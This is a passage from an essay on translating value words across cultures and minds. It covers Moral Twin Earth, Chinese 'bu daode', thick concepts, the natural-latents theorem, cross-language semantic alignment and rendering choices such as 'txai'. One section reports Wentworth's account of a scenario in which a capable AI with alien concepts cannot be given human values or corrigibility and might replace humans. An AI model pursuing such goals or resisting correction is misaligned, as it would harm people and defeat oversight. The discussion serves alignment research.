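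Horgan and Timmons replied in the early 1990s with Moral Twin Earth, an imagined planet where people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to recommend, praise and blame. Suppose our use of "right" tracks whatever produces the most pleasure overall, while theirs tracks conformity to certain accepted rules. If "right" worked like "water", a visitor from Earth who called an act wrong and a native who called it right could both be correct, because they would be discussing different properties. Horgan and Timmons think the two would obviously be disagreeing. They conclude, much as Hare did, that an interpreter should translate a value word by its role in guiding action.

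Sayre-McCord accepts that the two peoples may be disagreeing but defends the comparison with water. Any two samples of liquid are alike in some ways and different in others. Both may be drinkable, for example, but collected at different times. We use chemistry to decide which similarities matter when we ask whether both are water, and moral theory to decide which matter when we ask whether two acts are both good. So the word used on Moral Twin Earth means *good* if people there use it in response to things that really are good, even if a scientist would find nothing in common between those things and the ones we call good. In our own arguments, likewise, we take a utilitarian and an egalitarian to be talking about justice even though they judge institutions by different standards.

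A community might have a word that we are inclined to translate as "justice". The word guides action, but it covers only what conforms to the community's existing social rules, which aren't even roughly just. Sayre-McCord would say that these people are talking about what their society approves. We would still disagree with them about what to do, but "justice" would be a bad translation, which Hare's rule misses. The interpreter has the same problem with "dorva", because custom can guide people as firmly as any value does.

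He also suggests a way to tell the difference. People who call everything that glitters "gold" may still mean gold, provided they would stop using the word for brass once they learned what brass is. The interpreter can check whether her hosts revise their use of "dorva" similarly, for example by starting to doubt that the drinking order is dorva when they learn that it leaves the youngest children ill with thirst. If no such discovery ever changes what they say, they probably mean *customary*.

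The drawback is that the interpreter has to rely on her own moral views to decide which discoveries ought to matter. Two interpreters with different views could translate the same word differently. Sayre-McCord admits that people agree far less about value than about water, which makes cases like Moral Twin Earth harder to judge.

Plunkett and Sundell reject the premise that real disagreement requires shared meaning, as does *Moral Kombat*, a later reply to Horgan and Timmons. Two councillors might agree on every fact about a canal boat and use the word "home" in different senses, yet still argue over whether the boat is a "home". They are arguing about how the council should use the word, and perhaps about whether the owner can be evicted. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation* and think it is very common. The missionary and the islander could be having this kind of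 argument about "good".

If that is right, a heated argument doesn't prove that two people mean the same thing by a value word. Settling the translation wouldn't end the practical conflict either. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows what is right in our sense and what is right in theirs, but would still have to choose which to follow. An interpreter therefore does better to record separately what a word does and what people apply it to, since a single English equivalent would hide one of them.

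### "Immoral" in Chinese and English

The missionary and twin-planet cases are imagined, but Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Immorality East and West*, tested a real translation. They examined *bu daode*, the standard dictionary translation of "immoral" into Chinese. When they asked 16 bilingual students in Hong Kong to translate "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode* and the other wrote a variation of it. Another 31 all preferred it to a word closer to "evil".

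In the first study, about 600 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…" in English or Chinese. Their 1,259 examples fell into 46 categories. Canadians and Australians most often mentioned stealing. In Shanghai the most common answers were littering and spitting in the street, and mainland students almost never mentioned killing.

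People complaining about someone they know may simply think of everyday faults, so the second study gave everyone the same list. A new group of 480 students labelled 26 acts "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". The percentages who chose "immoral" included these:

| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting on a public street | 11% | 42% | 70% |
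| Swearing loudly in public | 16% | 35% | 75% |
| Being disrespectful to one's parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
| Cheating on one's spouse | 83% | 92% | 79% |
| Stealing someone's belongings | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |

The 58% of Beijing students who declined to call killing immoral all called it wrong. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students may have seen killing as a matter for the law and too extreme to describe with a word about character. Similarly, English speakers wouldn't call a massacre "rude", even though they condemn it.

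To find out what the label "immoral" tracked, participants in a third study, 443 people in the United States and mainland China, labelled the same acts and rated how harmful and how uncivilised each one was on six-point scales. On average, Americans rated the acts they called immoral 1.65 points more harmful and 0.69 points more uncivilised than those they called merely wrong. For Chinese participants, the gap was only 0.36 points for harm and 0.84 for incivility. Yet the two groups' harm ratings correlated at 0.80, so they largely agreed about which acts were harmful.

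The Hong Kong students answered in Chinese, using the same word as the students in Beijing, but their answers fell between the Beijing and Western ones. The choice of word therefore can't account for the whole difference. Buchtel and colleagues attribute the in-between answers to Hong Kong's mixed heritage, especially in moral education.

Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, looked for a better Chinese equivalent of "immoral". They asked people to list examples of various kinds of bad behaviour. Killing appeared on 82% of American lists of immoral acts, but only one of 57 Chinese participants listed it as *bu daode*. They then tried *bu lunli*, roughly "unethical", for which people listed insults, adultery and neglect of one's parents. Only two of its ten most common examples were also among the American top ten. *Bu hefa* shared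 four, including murder and rape, but it means "illegal". Different Chinese words seem to cover different parts of what English calls "immoral".

Under Hare's rule, *bu daode* would count as a translation of "immoral", since people use both words to condemn. An interpreter who looked only at what people apply the word to could make the worse mistake of concluding that Beijing students think spitting is worse than murder. She can avoid both errors by collecting the other words of condemnation and finding out which acts each one covers. Unlike the missionary and the islanders, who admire different people, the Chinese and Western participants condemned many of the same acts but used different words to do it.

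### Predicting the next use of "cruel"

So far the interpreter has been able to see which acts people apply a word to. She will also need to predict how they will use it in new cases, and a learner trying to understand our values has to do the same with our words. Thick concepts such as cruelty look like the easiest place to start, because part of their meaning is descriptive.

In 1981, John McDowell argued against the view that a thick concept consists of a description, which determines what the concept covers, and an attitude attached to it. If that view were right, an outsider could learn the description of "cruel", ignore the attitude, and still know what people would call cruel next. McDowell held that no outsider could do this, and concluded that the description can't be what determines the concept's use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls this the *disentangling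 argument* and illustrates it with "chaste", though it applies equally to "cruel".

An example shows why someone might agree with McDowell. If the outsider decides that "cruel" means *deliberately causing pain*, her definition wrongly includes a dentist who works without anaesthetic in an emergency, and leaves out a man who lets his sister go on believing that her missing son is alive because her hope amuses him. She can amend the definition to handle both, but the next case may not fit it either. People who use the word see what cruel acts have in common because they already know what is wrong with cruelty. Bernard Williams, who supported McDowell's argument, thought that an anthropologist need not share her hosts' values to understand such a word, but must at least "grasp imaginatively" its point.

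Hare thought that what a word like "rude" describes could be separated from the criticism it expresses. English may have no neutral word for the same behaviour, but someone could invent one, or say "rude" in a tone that cancels the criticism. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who see nothing wrong with overt sexual displays can still agree that an act is "lewd" in a neutral sense. But they may be relying on what they know about the people who do object, so their agreement doesn't show that a learner with no idea why anyone objects could apply the word equally well.

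McDowell's conclusion also goes further than his example requires. *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* argues that a description can leave a word's use open whether or not evaluation is part of its meaning. The same is true of ordinary descriptive words. The dictionary definition of "weed" won't tell a new gardener which plants to pull up, so she has to learn what other gardeners want from a flower bed. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that McDowell's argument assumes too much about what non-cognitivists must believe. These replies weaken the argument as a theory of meaning, but the outsider still faces the same difficulty.

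If Hare is right, a teacher could describe cruelty to a learner that lacks human concerns, and the learner could then apply the word correctly without minding cruelty. Getting it to mind would be a separate task. If McDowell is right, no description or list of examples will be enough until the learner can represent what people care about. Williams's example of the anthropologist suggests that the learner could represent these concerns without sharing them, though it would need a good model of people who do.

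Language models give this some support. They have no bodies that cruelty could hurt, yet in the test by Huang and colleagues they matched actions to named values almost as well as human experts. But they learned from a vast amount of writing by people who care about cruelty and often explain why they find something cruel, so they may have acquired the imaginative grasp that Williams asked for. Their success therefore doesn't refute McDowell, and we can infer little from it about a system that learned from weather records.

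### Whether charity extends to values

The interpreter has drawn on her own concerns throughout. She guessed that "dorva" might mean *good* because she too thinks well of people who nurse the sick. Davidson held that charity has to cover desires and values as well as beliefs. The interpreter infers people's desires from their actions, and a strange enough desire could explain any action. A man who runs indoors when it rains may want to stay dry, or he may love the rain and want to deny himself a pleasure. She can't choose between such explanations unless she assumes that he mostly wants things she can see some point in wanting.

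That assumption is reasonable for human beings, who all get hungry, feel pain and depend on other people as children. But consider a mind with no hunger, pain or kin that drifts alone through a cloud of dust, arranging the grains into rings. It emits one kind of pulse, "ket", before it preserves a ring, and another before it breaks one up. If the interpreter damages a ket ring, the mind repairs it, even when this takes a lot of energy. If she blocks its usual method, it finds another.

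She can conclude that ket rings matter to the mind in some way, although she has no interest in rings herself. She has to assume that it knows roughly where the rings are and acts sensibly to get what it is after, but not that it wants what she would want. The mind keeps trying different routes to the same result, which is evidence of a goal, whatever she thinks of that goal. Davidson could object that without any shared values she has no reason to see a goal at all, since rivers make regular patterns too. But a river whose channel has been blocked doesn't return to the same bend by several different routes.

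She will have much more trouble saying what kind of value "ket" expresses, because the tests she used on "dorva" no longer help. She distinguished *good* from *pleasant* by looking for people doing what they did not enjoy, but she has no reason to think that this mind enjoys anything. She also needed a community to distinguish *good* from *customary*. She could follow Grandy's principle of humanity and ask what she would want in its place, but that would tell her very little, because she doesn't know which of her wishes she would still have if she had never had a body or a family. If she called the rings beautiful or sacred, she would be describing her own reaction. The evidence supports little more than translating "ket" as "to be kept".

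Charity about values is therefore a good first guess when the learner is human, but an interpreter can recognise that something matters to a mind without assuming that the mind shares her values. She does need some shared concerns before she can translate a word as "cruel" or "fair". An AI system trained on human text may have learned to write "I'd hate to let you down" without the concern that people express with that sentence, so she could easily assume shared concerns too early. She can get better evidence by looking at what the system will give up, and for what, without being instructed to.

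## Testing whether a concept has a counterpart

An interpreter may know which acts her hosts condemn with a word without knowing whether they have a concept that matches one of hers. A *counterpart* is a concept of the learner's that picks out the same thing as the teacher's, exactly or nearly. If the learner has a counterpart for bribery, the teacher only has to find it and attach the word to it; otherwise she has to build the idea from concepts the learner does have.

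Two minds can make the same predictions by different means, as Quine's argument about translation suggests, so a learner's predictions can't settle whether it has a counterpart to the teacher's concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, avoided part of this difficulty by asking what a teacher's concept must be like for every learner of a certain broad kind to have a counterpart. The teacher can then examine her own concept instead of searching the learner's mind.

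### What guarantees a counterpart

Suppose Alice and Bob watch the same stream of numbers. Alice thinks someone is rolling a loaded die. Bob predicts the numbers with a large neural network and has never heard of dice. They would offer the same odds on any number that might come up. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* uses this case to ask whether anything in Bob's network corresponds to Alice's idea of the die's bias. The bias is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity in a model that helps explain the observed data.

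Call the first hundred numbers *X*₁ and the next hundred *X*₂. A latent *L* *mediates* between them if someone who knows *L* gets no further help from *X*₁ in predicting *X*₂:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = P(*X*₁ | *L*) × P(*X*₂ | *L*)

The bias mediates, since anyone who knows exactly how the die is loaded can ignore the last hundred rolls when betting on the next hundred. A latent is *redundant* if someone could work it out from either observation alone:

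*L* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of its photograph, because any one patch shows the colour. The die's bias is nearly redundant, because either batch of rolls gives a reasonable estimate. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a *natural latent*.

Their theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that Alice's latent *A* and Bob's latent *B* each mediate between *X*₁ and *X*₂. If *A* is also redundant, it is a function of *B*, whatever *B* may be, so anyone who knew *B* could work out *A*. If *A* is not redundant, Bob could have a latent from which nobody could work out *A*. Alice is therefore guaranteed that her latent can be worked out from Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

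In the exact case, a short proof shows that redundancy is enough. Fix any value of *B*. Since *B* mediates, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are now independent, and so are *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂). But Bob must agree that those two quantities are always equal, because he assigns the same probabilities as Alice. If two independent quantities are always equal, neither can vary. So *A* has a single value for each value of *B*.

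Wentworth and Lorell prove that redundancy is necessary by noting that Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent. *X*₁ trivially mediates, because someone who knows *X*₁ can't learn anything more from it about *X*₂. A guarantee that covers every possible Bob must cover this one, so *A* must be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so *A* must be a function of *X*₂ too, as redundancy requires.

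The guarantee is only that Alice's latent can be worked out from Bob's, which may also contain a great deal that hers doesn't. Each can be worked out from the other only if Bob's is natural too. An engineer who can look inside Bob's network can check whether it is. If she finds activity that mediates between the two batches of numbers, that activity must encode at least the bias. If she can also estimate the activity from either batch, then it and the bias encode each other.

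Real observations rarely fit such conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell which side was more common in the first, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias would then have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

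Temperature is the standard case of a concept that passes. In a container of gas at equilibrium, we get almost the same temperature from every chunk large enough to measure, so temperature is approximately redundant. It also mediates, because once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk is almost no help in predicting the motion in another chunk some distance away. An alien physicist might never have thought of temperature. But if she predicts the chunks as well as we do, and some quantity in her theory accounts for how they vary together, we could calculate the temperature from that quantity.

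### Bribery as a concept that fails

Suppose a builder and an official talk in private, and the builder later hands the official an envelope of money. Let *X*₁ record whether they made a deal during the talk, which they do with probability one half, and let *X*₂ record the handover. The payment is a bribe if they made a deal and a loan repayment if they didn't, but the handover looks the same either way.

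Alice's latent is whether the payment is a bribe. It mediates, because the talk and the handing over are independent to begin with. It isn't redundant. Alice can read it off the talk, but the sight of the envelope leaves her exactly as uncertain as she was before:

*H*(bribe | *X*₁) = 0 bits

*H*(bribe | *X*₂) = 1 bit

Here *H* is the uncertainty that remains. Bob's model needs no latent. He gives the deal a probability of one half, describes the handing over separately, and multiplies the probabilities. His predictions match Alice's exactly, but nothing in his model distinguishes bribes from repayments.

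Bob has the information, since he observes the talk, but he doesn't need to remember it when he comes to the envelope because it won't improve his predictions about the envelope. Alice connects the two because she cares what the money is for. Many value concepts depend on the past in this way. Whether taking a coat is theft depends on whose coat it is, and whether touching someone is assault may depend on what they agreed to an hour earlier.

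The failure removes the guarantee, but Bob might still have the concept for some other reason. He might also observe more. Suppose that the official later awards a contract, which the builder wins nine times out of ten after a deal and one time in ten without one. The talk and the award are now related, and Bob needs something to explain the relation. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives an equation for how far a concept falls short of redundancy across two observations. For each observation, take the information about the concept that the other would still add. The sum of these two amounts is the *shortfall*:

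shortfall = information the concept carries about the observations − information the observations share + shared information the concept leaves unexplained

For the talk and the envelope, the shortfall is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 bit. The talk and the award share 0.531 bits of information, so the shortfall drops to 0.469 bits. If the builder always won after a deal and never otherwise, the shortfall would be zero, and any Bob who could explain the relation would have a counterpart.

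Even that counterpart might not be quite what Alice wanted. It would match her concept in every case that arises, because in those cases deals always lead to contracts. The theorem doesn't cover an official who takes the money and then does nothing for the builder. Most people would still call the payment a bribe, but Bob might not if his latent tracked rigged contracts.

Concepts of character do better on this test than concepts of acts with a hidden history. A person's generosity shows in what she gives in March and in June, much as a die's bias shows in two batches of rolls. Her giving in either month gives some idea of how generous she is, and someone who already knew how generous she is would learn little about June from March. A learner that predicted her giving in both months would need something like the concept of generosity, though it could have that concept without admiring her.

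### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree about two parts of the world and the boundary between them. They can disagree about everything else and can have learned from different sources. But a learner trained on weather records predicts nothing about officials and envelopes, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It also doesn't apply directly when a learner predicts much better than we do, which is when we would most expect unfamiliar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell add that even when natural latents exist, people and learners have to work out which words refer to which latents.

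Exact natural latents are also very fragile, since 1% noise can destroy one while leaving nearly all of the statistical relation between two variables in place. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* considers a fair coin toss and a record of it that has a 1% chance of being replaced with a random entry. The toss and the record share 0.955 bits of information, but only a constant function of the toss is certain to agree with a function of the record, because every combination of toss and record is possible.

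Most comparisons therefore have to rely on approximate matches, which introduce some error. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* considers two cameras in opposite corners of a room and calculates this error for measurements that follow a bell curve. Even as the two views become nearly identical, the best concept that explains everything they share can't be inferred from one camera with an error below about half a bit. An observer can reduce the error by accepting a concept that leaves some of the agreement unexplained. In one worked case, leaving 7% of the agreement unexplained reduced the error by 40%.

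An error of half a bit hardly matters for temperature, which we can measure to several decimal places. The same figure may not apply to yes-or-no concepts such as bribery, but if it did, the error would remove much of the concept, because a yes-or-no concept contains only one bit.

The case where Alice and Bob agree only approximately is more disputed. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a line that carries a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the output matches the input, while Bob is almost sure that the line is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. By the usual measure of distance between probability distributions, they are only about 50 bits apart, which seems small compared with a million. But Alice's natural latent is the entire message, and Bob's is empty.

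Several readers doubted that this matters in practice. One replied that Alice and Bob have very different evidence, and that an AI system and a person who learned from somewhat different data need not differ that much. The same reader argued that a short piece of evidence can rightly overturn a scientist's whole picture of the brain. A sensible mind might also keep separate concepts for the working line and the broken one, and then ask which it was dealing with. I find these replies persuasive about ordinary cases, but they involve conceding that a teacher can't use the usual measure of distance to tell whether she and a learner are close enough.

 

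One partial repair is for Alice and Bob to both construct their latents by a particular resampling method. This limits how much the information in their latents can differ, though the limit loosens as the number of observations grows. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers another. If someone averages several models of share prices and finds a latent that stays natural however she weights them, that latent is approximately natural under each model separately. The test fails if one of the models returns random prices.

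These tests don't show whether the learner cares about human values. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that a system could accurately represent concepts as ones people use while pursuing unrelated goals. To pursue human values, it would have to connect its own goals to those concepts.

### How well words match across languages

The theorem describes what must happen under certain conditions, but we can also look at how often concepts match. Languages are a good place to start because dictionaries already list the supposed counterparts. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared the words for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using a computer model of how each word occurs in its language's Wikipedia.

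They took a word such as "Tuesday", found the hundred words closest to it in English use, and translated them into Danish. They then measured how well the English words' distances from "Tuesday" correlated with the Danish words' distances from "tirsdag", repeated the procedure from Danish to English, and averaged the two correlations. "Tuesday" scored high because it is close to the other days of the week in both languages. "Beautiful" and the French "beau" scored low. In English, "beautiful" is close to "colourful" and "delicate", but their French translations are much further from "beau", which is close to the words for brother, father and uncle. Those family words are probably there because the French for "brother-in-law" is *beau-frère*, so the method picks up some accidents of vocabulary along with differences in meaning.

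A score of 1 would be a perfect match. Two collections of English text scored only 0.53 when Thompson and colleagues compared them with each other, which is a better standard for judging these averages:

| Words | Average alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| The best-aligned words for numbers, times and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
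| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

Of the 21 subject areas, quantity, time and kinship aligned best, and words about the house aligned worst. Emotions and values came seventh from the bottom, just below social and political relations and just above clothing, which people still manage to discuss across languages. So value words match less well than most, but they aren't exceptional.

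Thompson and colleagues think that numbers and kinship terms match across languages because they form tightly structured systems. Once a language counts in tens, "five" and "ten" must relate to each other much as "cinco" and "diez" do. Words for concrete things did not match more closely than abstract words. If structure explains the matches, a value concept that belongs to a system, such as debt with its amounts and due dates, might have closer counterparts than one such as charm.

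Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, reach a different conclusion about abstract words. Using Wikipedia in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages, they found that abstract meanings vary more than concrete ones. They also found that languages agree more about how words relate within a subject than about how different subjects relate to one another. A learner might therefore place cruelty near spite, as its teacher does, but relate both to subjects outside morality differently than the teacher does. The two studies used different methods, and their disagreement leaves open whether the abstractness of value words is itself a problem.

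Both found that meanings differ more between more distant cultures. Thompson and colleagues found this even after they allowed for geography and shared linguistic history. The relation was clearest for words about food and drink, time, animals and the body, but they found no reliable relation for emotion words. A teacher therefore can't count on a learner from a similar culture to understand emotion words more as she does than a learner from a distant culture would. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* reports common dimensions of meaning across 53 languages, with some of the variation along them related to climate.

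These studies can't measure how often a concept has no counterpart at all. Thompson and colleagues chose meanings that are easy to translate and dropped any found in fewer than 20 of the languages. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that some languages have no word for "niece" or "lunch". Word use is also an imperfect guide to concepts. The correlation between Thompson and colleagues' scores and bilinguals' ratings of Dutch and English translations was only 0.33, rising to 0.60 for averages over whole subject areas. The scores are more useful for comparing kinds of words than for deciding whether any one value word has a counterpart.

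### Whether neural networks converge

Researchers have also compared AI systems in this way. Two networks have similar representations if they treat the same things as alike, for example by placing dogs closer to wolves than to teapots. Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks with different training data and objectives, including some trained on pictures and others on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, we could expect a capable learner to share many of our concepts simply because we live in the same world.

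Wentworth and Lorell cite this work among their reasons for thinking that concepts usually converge. They also note that engineers can often merge parts of separately trained networks, and that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible meaning. They separate these observations from their theorem, since convergence in practice doesn't guarantee convergence in a new case.

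A less ambitious explanation is that the networks converge because their training data reflects human interests. The photographs show what people thought worth photographing, and the text covers what they thought worth discussing. A picture model and a language model may both have a concept of a car because people pay attention to cars. The cameras also record the wavelengths that human eyes can see. The networks could therefore converge on concepts that a mind with other interests would not form.

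More varied data would reduce the problem, but people would still have chosen the instruments and decided what to measure. Physics also gives some reason to doubt that more data must lead to one set of concepts. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure at one scale and by the motion of its molecules at another, and moving between such descriptions requires choosing which details to ignore. Defenders of convergence can answer that these choices aren't arbitrary, since only a few summaries of a gas are useful for predicting its behavior.

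The models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested resembled one another far more than they resembled people. Shared data explains this better than a general convergence on reality does. Grandmasters were able to learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts, so those concepts are stronger evidence against the idea that minds start with the same concepts than against the idea that they can come to share them.

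Little of this evidence concerns values. The best evidence that current models have counterparts for value concepts is still their success in the test by Huang and colleagues. We can infer almost nothing from that success about a learner that has never read human writing.

### The dispute over natural abstractions

Wentworth claims in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that most human concepts summarise the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away, and that a wide range of minds would arrive at approximately the same concepts. This is a stronger claim than the theorem, which covers concepts that are natural latents, because it holds that most of our concepts are natural latents or close to it.

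In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, to this hypothesis. Wentworth says Yudkowsky largely rejects it and expects an AI system's concepts to be alien in the places that matter. He thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong, but gives him a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right.

He then works out what would follow if Yudkowsky were right:

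1. Someone will build AI systems that pursue goals with far more than human ability.
2. Their concepts will be so unlike ours that a faithful translation of a human concept would be extremely long, or wouldn't fit in the system at all.
3. Nobody could then reliably give such a system human values, or even instructions, because it couldn't represent what our words mean.
4. A system that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted that version and used fewer resources.
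5. The translation would fail once the system changed the world enough to reach cases where its version and ours came apart.

In that world, Wentworth considers 99% a reasonable estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the hypothesis is broadly true, the translation is short enough for people to find, and technical approaches to making AI safe become possible again.

Yudkowsky's reply made a narrower claim than this account suggests. He would not be surprised if an AI system had thoughts about electrons. He expects its concepts to differ more from ours when they concern what it can do, and most when they are *reflective*. A concept is reflective if where we draw its boundaries depends on facts about our own minds. "Easy to understand" is one of his examples. Easiness isn't a property of the environment, and an AI system that never experiences effort might instead sort problems by which of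 seven methods solves them. He thinks human values are heavily reflective, and so is *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it.

Yudkowsky suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether today's training methods could reliably direct a system towards any chosen goal, even one it could represent. Wentworth answered that he had little faith in those methods either, and that he was mostly hoping for other ways of directing a system.

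It is hard to say which concepts are reflective. A reader who asked for examples was told that "appealing" is reflective and that "apple" and "marriage" are not. Another reader objected that a Catholic priest may say a couple whose marriage the Church annulled were never married, while other people say they were, so what counts as a marriage also depends on who is judging. Many thick concepts probably fall between "apple" and "appealing", because they describe things outside us that we group together for reasons of our own.

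The best objection to Yudkowsky is that human minds are part of the environment too. A system that has to predict people needs to represent what they want and what they find painful, just as a system that predicts gases needs to represent temperature. A zoologist can learn what frightens a species of bird without being frightened by the same things. One reader compared predicting people to predicting a student's mistakes in mathematics, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. The reader saw no reason, though, to expect the system to adopt the values it had learned to represent.

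This objection partly holds for bribery. Bob had no use for the concept while he was predicting only talks and envelopes. If he also had to predict resignations, trials and angry letters to newspapers, he would have good reason to connect the envelope with the talk. But those predictions would only require a concept of payments that people discover and resent. Alice also thinks it wrong to take a bribe that nobody discovers, which leads to no trial or letters.

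## Choosing a rendering when there is no counterpart

When a learner has no counterpart for a value, the teacher still needs some way to refer to it. The words or device she chooses are its *rendering*. Most arguments about how to choose a rendering concern scripture and poetry, but nearly all the options come up in a small dispute over a record sleeve.

The Brazilian singer Milton Nascimento spent two weeks with the Cashinahua, an Amazonian people, who kept calling him and his companions *txai*. He decided to use the word as an album title. In *Perspectival Anthropology and the Method of Controlled Equivocation*, the anthropologist Viveiros de Castro (2004) describes how a friend asked him to write a sleeve note explaining that *txai* meant "brother". He answered that it could mean almost anything except "brother". A Cashinahua man uses *txai* for certain cousins, his mother's father, and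 any man whose sister he regards as equivalent to a wife. He may also use it for an outsider, or even an enemy, but not for his own brother. The closest translation is "brother-in-law".

### The translator's options

Nascimento's album came out as *Txai*, with a note by someone else. This is an example of *borrowing*, in which the translator keeps the foreign word and leaves people to learn it from use. Borrowing makes sense when every local word would mislead, because a new word brings no old associations. But people then have to guess its meaning from the situations in which they hear it. Nascimento, for example, had heard *txai* from people who were welcoming him, and he guessed that it meant "brother".

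The translator could use the nearest local word instead. "Brother-in-law" describes the relation correctly, but the friend thought it would make a ridiculous title. Newmark (1991) notes that close translations often make readers laugh or feel embarrassed when the author intended neither. Here, readers would laugh because "brother-in-law" loses the esteem that *txai* carries. According to an ethnologist whom Viveiros de Castro quotes, the Cashinahua regard the relation between brothers-in-law as the noblest that people can have. In English, a brother-in-law may just be someone your sister married.

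"Brother" conveys the esteem but is the wrong description. It has the same function because a Brazilian might say it to a stranger he wanted to welcome. Eugene Nida, an American linguist who advised Bible translators, called this approach *dynamic equivalence* in 1964. He wanted modern readers to respond to a passage much as its first readers had, and he cited a version of the New Testament in which Paul tells Christians to give one another a hearty handshake instead of a holy kiss. Readers understand such a translation at once. But as Newmark points out, the translator is writing what the author might have written in the new language, and readers can find out what is missing only by comparing the translation with the original or having someone translate it back.

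Calling a stranger "brother" also implies an underlying similarity that *txai* does not, because brothers are alike in having the same parents. Two brothers-in-law are linked by their different relations to the same woman, who is sister to one and wife to the other.

A fourth option is to define the word in simpler words that both sides already have. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has taken this furthest. She and her colleagues propose about 65 *semantic primes*, such as "someone", "want", "know", "say", "bad", "can" and "because", which they believe every human language can express, and they use only these to define other words. This lets anyone dispute a definition one part at a time. But the definitions are long, and they face the difficulty McDowell raised about "cruel", that they may not fit the next case. Other linguists doubt that every language has all the primes, and there is even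 less reason to expect a nonhuman mind to have them.

Viveiros de Castro prefers *controlled equivocation*. By an equivocation he means a failure to notice that two people are using the same word for different things. In one kind of Amazonian myth, a man lost in the forest reaches a strange village, gladly accepts a gourd of manioc beer, and finds it full of human blood, which is what his hosts call beer. Viveiros de Castro wants translators to keep such mismatches in view rather than remove them by finding the right equivalent. He calls this controlled in the sense that walking is a controlled way of falling. A sleeve note written this way might have set "brother" beside "brother-in-law" and explained why a people might think more highly of the second, so that Brazilian readers had to broaden their own idea of fellowship.

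Controlled equivocation is the most honest option, but it needs more common ground than Viveiros de Castro's theory seems to allow. He writes that different species, as Amazonian peoples understand them, are never talking about the same things. Yet he explains *txai* in terms of sisters, wives and cousins, whom his readers can pick out well enough to follow him. Davidson thought any such comparison needed this kind of common ground. Controlled equivocation also leaves someone who has read the note without a word for greeting the next visitor.

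### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever describe two strategies for a side that lacks a concept. In *bridging*, it finds a concept of its own to stand in for the foreign one. In *integration*, it acquires the foreign concept. They are writing about people who want to understand an AI system, but a learner trying to understand people could use the same strategies.

Some renderings work because their meaning is similar to the original's, as with "brother-in-law". The logician Gottlob Frege thought it unlikely that two people would attach exactly the same sense to a name, but held that they could still communicate if the senses were close. Other renderings share only part of the original's meaning, much as a verbal description of a painting leaves out a great deal but conveys some of what the painting shows.

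Where neither is available, Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what function a content serves for its users and finding another that serves the same function. Suppose one community only expresses pain, by saying "ouch", and another only reports it, by saying "I am in pain". Neither utterance strictly translates the other, since an "ouch" can't be true or false. But a listener who treats each as a substitute for the other will make good sense of what people say. Like dynamic equivalence, this method depends on someone's account of what the function is. Cappelen and Dever's own list includes explaining people's actions, judging whether they are rational, and changing what they believe, and they admit that it is very human.

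Integration looks easy, because anyone can adopt a word and defer to other people about its meaning. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of deferring. In *semantic deference*, deferring is part of the word's meaning, as with "gloobish", the word for whatever makes an AI system's red light flash. In *metasemantic deference*, other speakers determine what the word means, but it means only what their word means. A child who picks up "uncle" from adults talks about uncles, not about whatever adults call uncles.

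Borrowing is meant to achieve this second result, but nobody is sure what a very different mind would have to do for it to work. If words get their meaning from causal contact with other users, the learner may only need to spend time with people. But if meaning depends on conventions of truthfulness and trust, some AI systems may be unable to take part in them.

### How Spanish friars put Christianity into Maya

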